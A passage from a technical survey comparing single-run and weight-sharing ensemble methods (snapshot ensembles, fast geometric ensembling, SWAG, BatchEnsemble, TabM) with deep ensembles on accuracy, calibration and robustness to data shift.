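Later experiments by Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, were less favourable to snapshots. Their own method came from the discovery that a path with a single bend can connect the weights of two independently trained networks while the loss stays almost constant. Along the straight line between the same two networks, the error is very high. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 it reached 90% at the midpoint, which is no better than guessing.

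Networks along that path also make different predictions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint and a network further along the path. When the second network was at least about 40% of the way along, the pair was as accurate as the two endpoints together. This suggested that useful members might lie fairly close to a trained network, where training cycles much shorter than the 20 to 40 epochs typical of snapshot ensembles could reach them.

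Fast geometric ensembling first trains a network normally for about 80% of the usual time. For the rest of the budget, the learning rate moves in straight lines between a high value $\alpha_1$ and a low value $\alpha_2$. With cycles of $c$ updates, where $c$ is even, and $t(i)=\frac1c(\mathrm{mod}(i-1,c)+1)$ as the position of update $i$ in its cycle, the schedule is

$$\alpha(i)=\begin{cases}(1-2t(i))\,\alpha_1+2t(i)\,\alpha_2 & \text{if } 0<t(i)\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt](2-2t(i))\,\alpha_2+(2t(i)-1)\,\alpha_1 & \text{if } \tfrac12<t(i)\le 1.\end{cases}$$

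The method saves a copy of the network halfway through each cycle, when the learning rate equals $\alpha_2$, and averages the predictions of all the copies. For a 164-layer ResNet with a budget of 150 epochs, Garipov and colleagues trained normally for 125 epochs and then ran four-epoch cycles for 22 epochs, with $\alpha_1=0.05$ and $\alpha_2=0.0005$. The rate reached $\alpha_2$ after 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 of those epochs, which gave six members. For VGG-16 they used two-epoch cycles, $\alpha_1=0.01$ and 22 members.

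The table compares one run of each method with independent networks on CIFAR-100.

| CIFAR-100 error, % (Garipov and colleagues) | VGG-16 | ResNet, 164 layers | Wide ResNet, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 27.4 | 21.5 | 19.2 |
| Snapshot ensemble, one run | 26.4 | 20.9 | 17.9 |
| Fast geometric ensemble, one run | 25.7 | 20.2 | 17.7 |
| Two independent networks | 25.28 | 19.04 | 17.48 |
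| Three independent networks | 24.45 | 18.59 | 17.01 |

Neither single-run method matched two independent networks with any of the architectures, and the same was true on CIFAR-10. The snapshots achieved 34%, 21% and 59% of the accuracy gain from three independent networks, and the fast geometric ensembles achieved 58%, 45% and 68%. Huang's result, equivalent to two independent networks, therefore looks better than typical. It falls within the range that Ashukha and colleagues found on CIFAR, where five snapshots had deep ensemble equivalent scores between 1.0 and 2.9.

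With enough compute for three training runs, another option is to make each one a snapshot run and average all the resulting members. Garipov and colleagues compared this with averaging three ordinary networks. The ordinary networks were more accurate in five of six comparisons and only 0.04 points behind in the sixth. They also needed only three forward passes per prediction, while each snapshot run needed several. Three fast geometric runs beat three ordinary networks on CIFAR-100 with all the architectures, but on CIFAR-10 only with VGG-16.

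Fast geometric ensembling is most attractive when a trained network already exists. Training a 50-layer ResNet with an ImageNet error of 23.87% for five more epochs produced a four-member ensemble with an error of 23.31%. Huang and colleagues achieved about the same error with two snapshots from a full 90-epoch run.

### SWAG: a distribution fitted to the training path

One can fit a distribution to the weights that training visits and sample any number of members from it, instead of keeping particular checkpoints. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) does this with a Gaussian. Its method, SWAG, extends stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights along the last part of a run and uses the result as one network.

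An implementation has five steps:

1. Train the network normally, then continue with a constant and fairly high learning rate so that the weights keep moving. In the 300-epoch CIFAR runs, collection started after epoch 160.
2. After each epoch, update the running mean of the weights, $\bar\theta$, and the running mean of their squares, $\overline{\theta^2}$. The variance of each weight is then $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\overline{\theta^2}-\bar\theta^2$, computed element by element.
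3. Store the deviation $\theta_i-\bar\theta$ as a column of a matrix $\hat D$, and keep only the latest $K$ columns.
4. Draw each member as
$$\tilde\theta=\bar\theta+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2,$$
where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are vectors of independent standard normal numbers, with one entry per weight and one per column of $\hat D$.
5. If the network uses batch normalisation, pass training data through each new member to recompute the layer averages it relies on. Then average the members' predictions.

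The first random term in step 4 varies each weight separately. The second varies many weights together, in the directions training moved them. Each term alone would account for the full variance of the weights, so the formula halves the variance of each.

Step 5 is easy to overlook, and skipping it makes the NLL much worse. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used a random 10% of the training data for this step. The learning rate in step 1 also matters because it controls how widely the weights spread, and so how different the members are. Maddox and colleagues recommend choosing it by likelihood on validation data.

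SWAG saves training but not storage. Its distribution takes $K+2$ vectors the size of the network, so a rank of $K=20$, used in one experiment, needs 22 vectors, over four times as many as a five-member deep ensemble. These vectors do not have to be in the processor's memory. Prediction also takes a lot of compute, since most of the experiments averaged the predictions of 30 networks drawn from the distribution. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, about three draws were enough to match the NLL of the averaged weights used as a single network, and further draws improved on it. Accuracy took about 30 draws to stabilise and was then roughly the same as that single network's, so sampling mostly improved the predicted probabilities.

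Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with deep ensembles using a 164-layer ResNet on clean CIFAR-100 images:

| Method (Maddox and colleagues) | Training runs | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 3 members | 3 | 0.692 |
| SWAG | 1 | 0.660 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 5 | 0.648 |
| SWAG, three runs combined | 3 | 0.618 |

One SWAG run falls between three and five independent networks on likelihood, much better than snapshots did in Garipov's experiments. However, these likelihoods are raw, and Maddox and colleagues attribute SWAG's lead over the three networks to calibration, noting that the networks' accuracy was high at 82.1%. Temperature scaling might have closed much of the gap. In the calibrated comparison by Ashukha and colleagues, ten SWAG members matched about four independent networks at best.

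### Why one run limits the variety of members

Huang and colleagues tested whether snapshots reach different solutions by mixing the weights of two of them,

$$\theta(\lambda)=\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\theta_2,$$

and measuring the test error as $\lambda$ went from 0 to 1. A spike in between means that the two snapshots are in different basins. For the 40-layer DenseNet, there was a spike between the final snapshot and most of the earlier ones. Without the cycles, the last two copies before the end of the run appeared to be in the same basin as the final network. The predicted probabilities of cyclic snapshots were also less correlated.

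Fort and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they plotted the predictions of many checkpoints from three runs in two dimensions, the checkpoints from each run formed a separate cluster. But in their runs of small convolutional networks, the learning rate only ever decreased. Those checkpoints are comparable to Huang's control without cycles, and the two papers agree on that control.

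An experiment in the appendix of Fort's paper is closer to a snapshot ensemble. It used a cyclical sampler to train an 18-layer ResNet for three cycles of 50 epochs. Like snapshot ensembling, the sampler restarts the learning rate, but it also adds noise to the gradients. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from different cycles of one run differed significantly less than independently trained networks, although the sampler did well in absolute terms. Fort and colleagues think this is because the cycles share starting weights. In a separate test, they found that changing the starting weights adds more variety than changing the order of training examples.

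A restart can move a network into another basin without making its predictions as different as those of a network trained from scratch. Some of the spikes in Huang and colleagues' plots may also be an artefact of batch normalisation. Garipov and colleagues recompute the batch-normalisation averages for every network on a path because the endpoints' averages do not carry over. Huang and colleagues do not mention this step, and without it, mixed weights can perform badly even inside one basin.

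Fast geometric ensembles use shorter cycles than snapshot ensembles, so their members are closer together in weight space. In the 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, successive members of a fast geometric ensemble were about 7 units apart, and successive snapshots about 40. Two members of the same fast geometric ensemble disagreed on 14.57% of test images, while two independent networks disagreed on 19.97%. The members were also slightly less accurate than the independent networks, at 78.0% against 78.5%. The method compensates by producing many members in one run.

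Members drawn from a fitted Gaussian can be even more alike than checkpoints from one run. Fort and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten training classes, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between five members. The divergence was 0.384 for independent networks, 0.153 for checkpoints from one run, 0.087 for a Gaussian fitted to the main directions of the training path, and 0.034 for a Gaussian that varied each weight separately. These Gaussians resemble SWAG but did not use its learning-rate schedule, which is designed to explore more widely. Such similarity is a concern for shifted data because averaging members that make the same overconfident mistake does not correct it.

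Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) connect basins directly to shared mistakes in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on different halves of CIFAR-10. When both copies ended in the same basin, the researchers built an ensemble from networks on the line between them and compared it with an ensemble of networks trained from different starting weights.

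| CIFAR-10, 22-layer ResNet (Hepburn and colleagues) | One basin | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two members give the same wrong answer | 19.7% | 10.5% |
| Two members give different wrong answers | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| Ensemble accuracy | 72.2% | 78.2% |

A VGG network gave almost the same result, with accuracies of 72.9% and 78.0%. The gap was only 1.4 points for simple fully connected networks. The members were interpolations, not snapshots, and the figures for different starting weights are averages over only two ensembles. The data shift was between the two halves of the training data, so the table does not show how either ensemble would handle corrupted images.

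Hepburn and colleagues also found that small learning rates and large batches made two copies more likely to end up in the same basin, because both reduce the noise in training. They cite an estimate of this noise, $g=\varepsilon(N/B-1)$, for learning rate $\varepsilon$, $N$ training examples and batch size $B$. Doubling the learning rate doubles the noise, which fits Huang's finding that restarts at 0.2 usually worked better than restarts at 0.1. The noise also falls as batch size grows, so snapshot settings may not transfer to training with very large batches, where a restart could leave the network in the basin it came from.

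### Evidence on shifted data

Few studies have tested snapshot ensembles directly on corrupted images. Huang and colleagues used only clean test sets, as did Garipov and colleagues in their main comparisons. On shifted data, Fort and colleagues measured the diversity of members but not the NLL or ECE of a snapshot ensemble.

Maddox and colleagues ran one relevant single-run test of SWAG, training networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on STL-10, which has similar classes but images from a different source. SWAG improved calibration substantially, while temperature scaling was ineffective. The test compared SWAG only with single networks and other approximate Bayesian methods. It therefore supports SWAG over one ordinary network under a moderate natural shift, but does not show how much of a deep ensemble's gain SWAG keeps.

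The most thorough test on corrupted images combined members from several runs. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that predictions vary little within a basin and much more between basins, so an ensemble should cover several basins and average within each. Their method, MultiSWAG, runs SWAG several times independently and draws 20 members from each run. They tested it with a 20-layer ResNet, following the corrupted CIFAR-10 protocol of Ovadia and colleagues.

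With the same number of training runs, MultiSWAG generally had a lower NLL than the deep ensemble, especially under severe corruption or with only a few runs. With ten runs each, it was also better calibrated at the higher severities. These results are not evidence that a single run can replace a deep ensemble, because MultiSWAG used as many independent runs as the deep ensemble. It also averaged 200 networks per prediction, while the deep ensemble averaged ten.

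Wilson and Izmailov also tested MultiSWA, which takes less computation than MultiSWAG because it uses only the averaged weights from each run. With the same number of runs and forward passes as a deep ensemble, it too had a lower NLL, especially under heavy corruption. Part of MultiSWAG's gain must therefore come from better individual members. Anyone already training a deep ensemble can improve it with little extra computation by averaging the weights within each run.

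Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) report in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* that ensembles drawn from low-loss regions beat deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and robustness to dataset shift. These regions extend the low-loss paths of Garipov and colleagues to many dimensions, and finding one takes only a few epochs from a trained network. A region can connect many independently trained networks, however, so the result may not hold for members from one run.

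*Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) speeds up ensemble training by adding random noise to network weights. On CIFAR-10-C, it was more accurate than a single model at every severity and about as accurate as a standard ensemble. Its calibration was weaker. On clean CIFAR data, it was better calibrated than a single model overall, but it trailed the standard ensemble by more in calibration than in accuracy.

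## Sharing one weight matrix: BatchEnsemble

Saving several networks from one training run reduces training compute, but the user still has to store and run every member as a full network. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) introduced BatchEnsemble, which mainly reduces storage instead. Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether members that share almost all their weights can make different mistakes. Much of the disagreement may come from how each study initialized the few weights that the members do not share.

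### How one matrix serves several members

Take a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and let $W$ be its $m\times n$ weight matrix, which all members share. Member $i$ also has a vector $r_i$ with one number per input and a vector $s_i$ with one number per output. Its own weight matrix is

$$W_i=W\circ(r_is_i^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The matrix $r_is_i^\top$ contains every product of a number from $r_i$ and a number from $s_i$. It has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of one another. A member therefore cannot adjust single weights. It can only rescale whole rows and whole columns of the shared matrix.

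This restriction is what makes the method efficient. For an input $x$, output $b$ of member $i$ is

$$\sum_a W_{ab}\,r_{i,a}\,s_{i,b}\,x_a=s_{i,b}\sum_a W_{ab}\,(r_{i,a}x_a),$$

because $s_{i,b}$ is the same in every term of the sum. For the whole layer,

$$W_i^{\top}x=\bigl(W^{\top}(x\circ r_i)\bigr)\circ s_i.$$

Each member scales its inputs, applies the shared matrix and scales the outputs, so the program never has to build $W_i$.

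For example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad r=(1,-1),\quad s=(-1,1),\quad x=(2,3).$$

The member's matrix has rows $(-1,2)$ and $(3,-4)$, so its outputs are $-2+9=7$ and $4-12=-8$. The shortcut first turns $x$ into $(2,-3)$. The shared matrix then gives $(-7,-8)$, and scaling by $s$ gives the same outputs, $(7,-8)$.

To process a batch, one puts the inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$. The matching rows of $R$ and $S$ hold the vectors of whichever member handles each input. With $\phi$ as the activation function, the layer computes

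$$Y=\phi\bigl(((X\circ R)\,W)\circ S\bigr).$$

All the members now share one matrix multiplication. To make a prediction, the program repeats each input once per member and averages the resulting probabilities. Wen and colleagues report that four members run this way are about three times as fast as four separate networks.

A dense layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights. Each member adds 512 + 512 = 1,024 numbers, so four members add 4,096, or 1.6%. Four independent layers would need 1,048,576 weights. In a convolutional layer, the vectors usually scale whole input and output channels, so with 3×3 kernels and 512 channels on each side, the same 4,096 numbers add only 0.17%. For $M$ members sharing a dense layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, the overhead as a fraction of the shared weights is $M(m+n)/(mn)$, which is larger for narrow layers. Separate biases or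 normalisation layers for each member add a little more.

### Feeding the batches

Training can either split each batch among the members or give every member the whole batch. Wen and colleagues split batches of 128 images among four members, so each member received 32. They considered 32 the fewest images per member that would work on CIFAR with batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's values using averages over the batch.

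With splitting, each member sees only a quarter of the images in an epoch. To compensate, Wen and colleagues trained for 375 epochs instead of the single model's 250. Each member then saw the equivalent of about 94 full epochs, while the shared matrix learned from all 375. They say that making the batch four times larger, without the extra epochs, works equally well. Splitting also helps keep the members different, because they see different images at each step.

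Repeating the batch avoids this shortfall but saves little training time, as Zamyatin and colleagues' timings showed. In their version, each member has its own loss.

Weight decay needs a small change because BatchEnsemble never builds the members' full matrices in memory. Wen and colleagues tried penalising the shared matrix alone and penalising the average of the members' matrices, which takes little computation. They found no difference between the two in practice.

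### Why the starting vectors matter

A deep ensemble relies on starting its members from different random weights. In BatchEnsemble, only the vectors $r_i$ and $s_i$ can provide this difference. Wen and colleagues set each entry to +1 or −1 at random. Any two members then have opposite signs on half their weights on average, so the cosine similarity of their starting matrices is close to 0, as it is for independent networks.

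Other implementations draw the entries from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected similarity between two members is then about

$$\frac{1}{(1+\sigma^2)^2},$$

which is 0.98 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.64 for $\sigma=0.5$. These members start out as moderately rescaled copies of one network.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared these choices directly in 2025. They trained four-member BatchEnsembles on CIFAR-10 with a 16-layer wide ResNet of about 2.7 million parameters. They used ten seeds and gave each member its own batch normalisation layer. They stopped training when the ensemble's NLL on held-out images no longer improved. The diversity row gives the entropy difference.

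| Clean CIFAR-10 (Fredsgaard and Schmidt) | Normal, σ = 0.1 | Normal, σ = 0.5 | Random signs | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, % | 11.0 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| NLL | 0.440 | 0.363 | 0.258 | 0.221 |
| ECE | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Diversity | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.086 |
| Epochs before stopping | 12 | 14 | 40 | 45 |

Random signs gave much better results on every measure. The members were even more diverse than those of the deep ensemble, but BatchEnsemble still performed worse than the deep ensemble. This is probably because its individual members were weaker, since one shared matrix has to work under four different patterns of sign flips.

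The two normal initialisations also stopped training much earlier, which could explain their higher error. A second part of the experiment, in which Fredsgaard and Schmidt gave each member its own validation images and used them to train the other members, helps to separate the two effects. This is safe with independent networks and lets the ensemble as a whole learn from all the data, but a shared matrix can leak information because it is also trained on each member's validation images.

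With σ = 0.5 and entirely separate validation sets, training ran for 59 epochs and the error fell to 7.8%, slightly better than the 7.9% for random signs in the table. But NLL rose to 0.432 and ECE to 0.050. The members scored almost as well on their validation images as on their training images, and much worse on the test set, which is what leakage would produce. The stopping rule relied on images that the network had in effect already learned, so training continued until the network was overconfident.

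With random signs, using separate validation sets made much less difference. NLL was 0.269, compared with 0.258 for a common set, and the usual gap between training and validation scores remained. A common validation set that no member trains on still gave the best NLL, and it is the safer choice for deciding when to stop training or for fitting a temperature.

The initialisation is easy to get wrong. Fredsgaard and Schmidt point to a large-scale study that describes its method as a "random sign initialization" of −0.5, although the term there refers to a normal distribution. Anyone using a library's BatchEnsemble layer should therefore check the code.

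### The original results

Wen and colleagues tested a 32-layer ResNet with four times the usual number of filters. The last column is the share of the deep ensemble's gain that BatchEnsemble kept.

| Clean test images (Wen and colleagues) | Single model | Dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble, 4 members | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, % | 95.31 | 95.72 | 95.94 | 96.30 | 64% |
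| CIFAR-100 accuracy, % | 78.32 | 78.89 | 80.32 | 81.02 | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 ECE, % | 3.27 | 2.89 | 2.37 | 2.32 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 ECE, % | 9.28 | 8.99 | 8.89 | 6.82 | 16% |

BatchEnsemble kept most of the accuracy gain on both datasets, but its calibration gain was large only on CIFAR-10. The table doesn't show variation across seeds, and the CIFAR-10 shares are based on total gains of less than one point. The longer training may also explain part of the improvement over the single model.

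A more demanding baseline is an ensemble of smaller networks with similar total memory. Four independent 14-layer networks, which together needed about 10% more memory than the BatchEnsemble, reached 95.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.09% on CIFAR-100. BatchEnsemble scored 0.35 and 1.23 points higher, respectively.

The evidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is thinner. Wen and colleagues show calibration as box plots for each severity, without giving the values. BatchEnsemble was about as accurate as dropout at every severity, and on average it was better calibrated than dropout as the corruption grew stronger. They treat the deep ensemble as an upper bound and report that combining BatchEnsemble with dropout was competitive with it. These results support BatchEnsemble over dropout under shift, but the paper does not claim that BatchEnsemble alone matches a deep ensemble.

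They also measured disagreement between members, divided by the error rate. With all the CIFAR-10 training data, BatchEnsemble fell between dropout and the deep ensemble, and Wen and colleagues blame the gap to the deep ensemble on the limits of rank-one changes. With half the data or less, its members were about as diverse as independent networks. Accuracy followed the same pattern:

| CIFAR-10 training data used (Wen and colleagues) | Single model | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble | Share kept |
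|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.22 | 95.61 | 96.09 | 45% |
| 50% | 92.20 | 92.93 | 93.01 | 90% |
| 20% | 82.32 | 86.08 | 86.17 | 98% |
| 10% | 69.37 | 76.75 | 76.77 | almost 100% |

With all the data, the share is 45% here but 64% in the main results. The 10% row is more reliable because the deep ensemble gained 7.4 points there.

Wen and colleagues attribute the pattern to how far training moves the weights. With little data, a network fits its training set quickly and stays close to its starting weights, so members keep their initial differences. They infer that BatchEnsemble should do best when the network is large relative to its dataset, which would also explain the larger accuracy gain on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class.

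### Later tests on image networks

Zamyatin and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in January 2026. Their CIFAR-10-C test included two versions of BatchEnsemble. The usual one scales whole channels, and the other changes the weights inside each convolution kernel.

| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 (Zamyatin and colleagues) | Single model | Dropout | BatchEnsemble, channels | BatchEnsemble, kernels | Deep ensemble |
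|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 55.8 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| NLL | 2.545 | 2.054 | 2.357 | 2.266 | 1.682 |
| ECE | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.275 | 0.206 |
| Diversity | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.039 | 0.176 |

The channel version of BatchEnsemble achieved 22% of the deep ensemble's NLL gain and 13% of its ECE gain. Its NLL improvement of 0.19 may be noise, because the 95% intervals are ±0.14 for the single model and ±0.16 for BatchEnsemble. Dropout achieved 57% of the deep ensemble's NLL gain with the same number of forward passes and no extra parameters.

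Kernel-level changes made the members more diverse and improved NLL and ECE, but accuracy fell to 52.1%. They also lose much of the storage saving, because for 3×3 kernels they add six numbers for every nine shared weights. Zamyatin and colleagues think much of the improvement came from individual members being less confident rather than from disagreement among members.

They then looked for the cause in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST. Pairs of BatchEnsemble members almost never disagreed on ordinary digits, corrupted digits or pictures of clothing, whereas independent networks disagreed substantially. In this experiment, the BatchEnsemble members' weights also had a cosine similarity near 1.

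In an earlier comparison, Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) also found weak results for BatchEnsemble on most networks. They used it as a baseline for their own method in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*. Each cell gives accuracy in percent and then NLL on clean test images, averaged over five runs.

| Accuracy, % / NLL (Laurent and colleagues) | Single model | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
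|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.0 / 0.238 | 92.9 / 0.257 | 95.1 / 0.156 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95.1 / 0.211 | 93.9 / 0.255 | 96.0 / 0.136 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 95.4 / 0.200 | 95.6 / 0.206 | 95.8 / 0.143 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 1.016 | 71.2 / 1.236 | 78.2 / 0.800 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.3 / 0.905 | 66.6 / 1.788 | 80.9 / 0.713 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 80.3 / 0.963 | 82.3 / 0.835 | 82.5 / 0.903 |

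BatchEnsemble was worse than the single model with both ordinary ResNets, and its accuracy was almost 12 points lower on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50. It was slightly more accurate than the single model on CIFAR-10 with the wide ResNet, and two points more accurate on CIFAR-100.

BatchEnsemble looks better in the last row than it should. Its NLL gain is more than twice the deep ensemble's, but only because the deep ensemble was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.229 compared with 0.130 for BatchEnsemble and 0.156 for the single model. Laurent and colleagues used much stronger data augmentation and label smoothing for this network on CIFAR-100 than for any other. Label smoothing trains a network to be less confident, and averaging lowers confidence further, so the deep ensemble was probably underconfident. With temperature scaling, the deep ensemble might have had the larger NLL gain.

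The ResNet-50 results may reflect unstable training more than a limit of the method. Laurent and colleagues had to lower BatchEnsemble's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.08 for stability, and on ImageNet they clipped its gradients to keep training from diverging.

### Width, training length or initialisation?

These studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Network | Starting vectors | Training | BatchEnsemble's accuracy |
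|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | ResNet-32 with four times the filters | Random signs | 375 epochs, split batches | Above the single model |
| Laurent and colleagues | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, wide ResNet | Not given | 75 epochs for ResNet-18, 200 for the others | Below it on the ResNets, above it on the wide ResNet |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Normal, σ = 0.5 | 75 epochs, repeated batches | Slightly below the single model |
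| Fredsgaard and Schmidt | Wide ResNet, 16 layers | Both kinds | Early stopping | Best with random signs |

Zamyatin and colleagues blame scale, and the CIFAR-10 results of Laurent and colleagues give some support to width as a cause. BatchEnsemble lost 1.2 points of accuracy on ResNet-50 but gained 0.2 on the wide ResNet, though both networks trained for 200 epochs with the same augmentation. These results also count against training length as the main cause, because BatchEnsemble lost slightly more accuracy on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18, which trained for far less time.

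However, width cannot be the whole explanation. Fredsgaard and Schmidt used a network with about a quarter as many parameters as ResNet-18, yet found that with random signs its members were more diverse than independent networks. They describe the result as a significant improvement over a single model.

Of the three explanations, only initialisation has been tested in a controlled experiment, where it made a large difference. Zamyatin and colleagues used the normal distribution with σ = 0.5, according to the appendix to the 2026 study. They describe this as following the original implementation, although the original paper recommends random signs. On clean CIFAR-10, their BatchEnsemble had 5% of the deep ensemble's entropy difference. In Fredsgaard and Schmidt's experiment, BatchEnsemble had 30% with σ = 0.5 and 123% with random signs.

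The gap between 5% and 30% shows that something besides initialisation also matters. Possible factors include the separate normalisation layers, the different optimiser and the different stopping rule. Training itself also seems to have made the MNIST members more similar, since members with σ = 0.5 should start with a cosine similarity of about 0.64 but had a value near 1 after training.

The set-ups behind the negative results are also not fully independent. Zamyatin and colleagues took their default settings from the software library that Laurent's team released, and used the same ResNet-18 schedule. Their findings suggest that BatchEnsemble can collapse to a single model when run in this common way, but don't prove that it always does. None of the four studies compared the two initialisations on corrupted images, so it is unknown how much of a deep ensemble's benefit random signs would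 recover there.

For an image classifier, the evidence favours using random signs, separate normalisation layers for each member, a wide network and a common validation set, and measuring diversity early. If the entropy difference is a few percent of what two independent networks give, as in the 2026 study, there is little reason to run the extra forward passes.

### Does the restricted weight space explain the failures?

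Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the sets of weights BatchEnsemble can represent have measure zero among the sets a deep ensemble can represent. This means that if one drew the weights of several independent networks at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that BatchEnsemble could represent them would be zero.

The proof compares two members' matrices, $A$ and $B$. If both come from the same shared matrix, dividing $A$ by $B$ entry by entry must give a matrix of rank one. Most pairs of matrices fail that test, so BatchEnsemble can't produce them. The parameter counts also show this limit. For the 512×512 layer with four members, BatchEnsemble has 266,240 parameters and the deep ensemble has 1,048,576, so BatchEnsemble can reach only a small part of the deep ensemble's weight space.

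The theorem is correct, but we can learn little about diversity from it because it applies to nearly any sharing of weights. If two of the four large networks in a deep ensemble had to share one weight out of millions, the set of weights the ensemble could reach would also have measure zero, but its predictions would hardly change.

A small set of weights can also contain very different functions. Suppose a classifier with two inputs and shared weights (1, 1) chooses its class by the sign of the output. A member with $r=(1,1)$ uses the sign of $x_1+x_2$, and a member with $r=(1,-1)$ uses the sign of $x_1-x_2$. The two members differ only by a rank-one change, but they disagree whenever $|x_2|>|x_1|$, which is half the time if the inputs are independent and have the same symmetric distribution. The theorem shows that BatchEnsemble cannot copy an arbitrary deep ensemble, but whether its members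 end up making the same predictions depends on training and has to be measured.

Some newer methods loosen the restriction. *LoMETab* (2026), a method for tabular data, multiplies the shared matrix element by element by $1+A_kB_k^\top$, where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are narrow matrices with $\rho$ columns each and the 1 stands for a matrix of ones. Any BatchEnsemble member fits this form when $\rho$ is at least 2, because a rank-one matrix minus a matrix of ones has rank at most 2. The method aims to control how much the members differ through the rank and the size of the starting values, not to give them the full freedom of a deep ensemble.

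Rank-1 Bayesian neural networks, which Dusenberry and colleagues introduced in 2020, keep the rank-one form but fit a probability distribution over the small vectors $r$ and $s$, while each shared weight has a single value. A prediction averages over vectors drawn from that distribution. If the distribution is a mixture with several peaks, each peak acts as a BatchEnsemble member with some random variation around it, but every draw still rescales the same shared matrix.

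### Better results on tables and time series

On tabular data, weight sharing can be a benefit in itself. Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), in *TabM*, built ensembles of 32 small fully connected networks and compared them on 46 datasets. Their comparison changed one thing at a time:

1. The baseline was an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members stopped training at their individual best points.
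2. Training the 32 networks together, still without shared weights, gave better results. One can then choose the stopping point and the other settings for the ensemble as a whole.
3. Replacing the separate weights with BatchEnsemble improved results again, although the members had far less freedom. Gorishniy and colleagues conclude that sharing acts as a strong regulariser, which keeps the networks from overfitting.
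4. Keeping only the first layer's input vector $r$ and removing all the other member-specific vectors did slightly better still. Removing only that first vector made results worse.
5. The final model, TabM, restores all the vectors but starts every scaling vector except the first at 1, so that only the first differs between members at the outset. This version performed best.

The first vector matters so much because it gives each member a differently scaled copy of the features before the shared weights mix them. Individually, TabM's members were weak and overfitted, but their average generalised well.

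Gorishniy and colleagues scored accuracy, ranking quality and squared error, not calibration. Nine of the 46 datasets have realistic train-test splits, eight of them from a benchmark that splits data by time, so they contain some natural shift. The main comparison pools these nine with 37 datasets split at random. It shows that BatchEnsemble can beat a deep ensemble on typical tabular tasks but does not isolate the advantage under temporal shift.

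Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, also tested the predicted probabilities, on five tabular datasets and two time series. They used random signs, ten members, five seeds and networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. In networks this small, the vectors take up a noticeable share of the memory. For the California housing data, BatchEnsemble needed 3,704 parameters, compared with 1,410 for one network and 14,100 for the deep ensemble.

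To create a shift, they found the two most influential numerical features in each table. They moved every example in the top or bottom 2.5% of either feature from the training set to the test set, so the models had to extrapolate to unusually high and low values. These examples made up about half of the test set.

On the shifted California data, the deep ensemble had the best NLL, and BatchEnsemble's was slightly worse. The table also shows the epistemic variance, which is the spread of the members' predictions around their average. The total variance also includes the noise that the members predict.

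| California housing (Blørstad and colleagues) | Single model | Dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error, no shift | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | about 0.097 | about 0.097 |
| Root mean squared error, shifted | about 0.54 | about 0.54 | about 0.18 | about 0.18 |
| Epistemic variance, no shift | 0 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Epistemic variance, shifted | 0 | 0.176 | 0.073 | 0.386 |
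| Total variance, shifted | 0.044 | 0.226 | 0.111 | 0.417 |

BatchEnsemble kept nearly all of the deep ensemble's large gain in accuracy, but its epistemic variance rose by only 0.072, compared with 0.385 for the deep ensemble. A system that uses disagreement to flag unfamiliar inputs would therefore get a much weaker signal from BatchEnsemble.

A larger variance can be less accurate. If the predicted variances were right on average, they would equal the mean squared error, which is about 0.03 for both ensembles. The deep ensemble's total variance is about 13 times that, and BatchEnsemble's is three to four times. A few extreme inputs probably dominate these averages, since the single model's variance was far too small on the same measure, yet its prediction intervals were the best calibrated.

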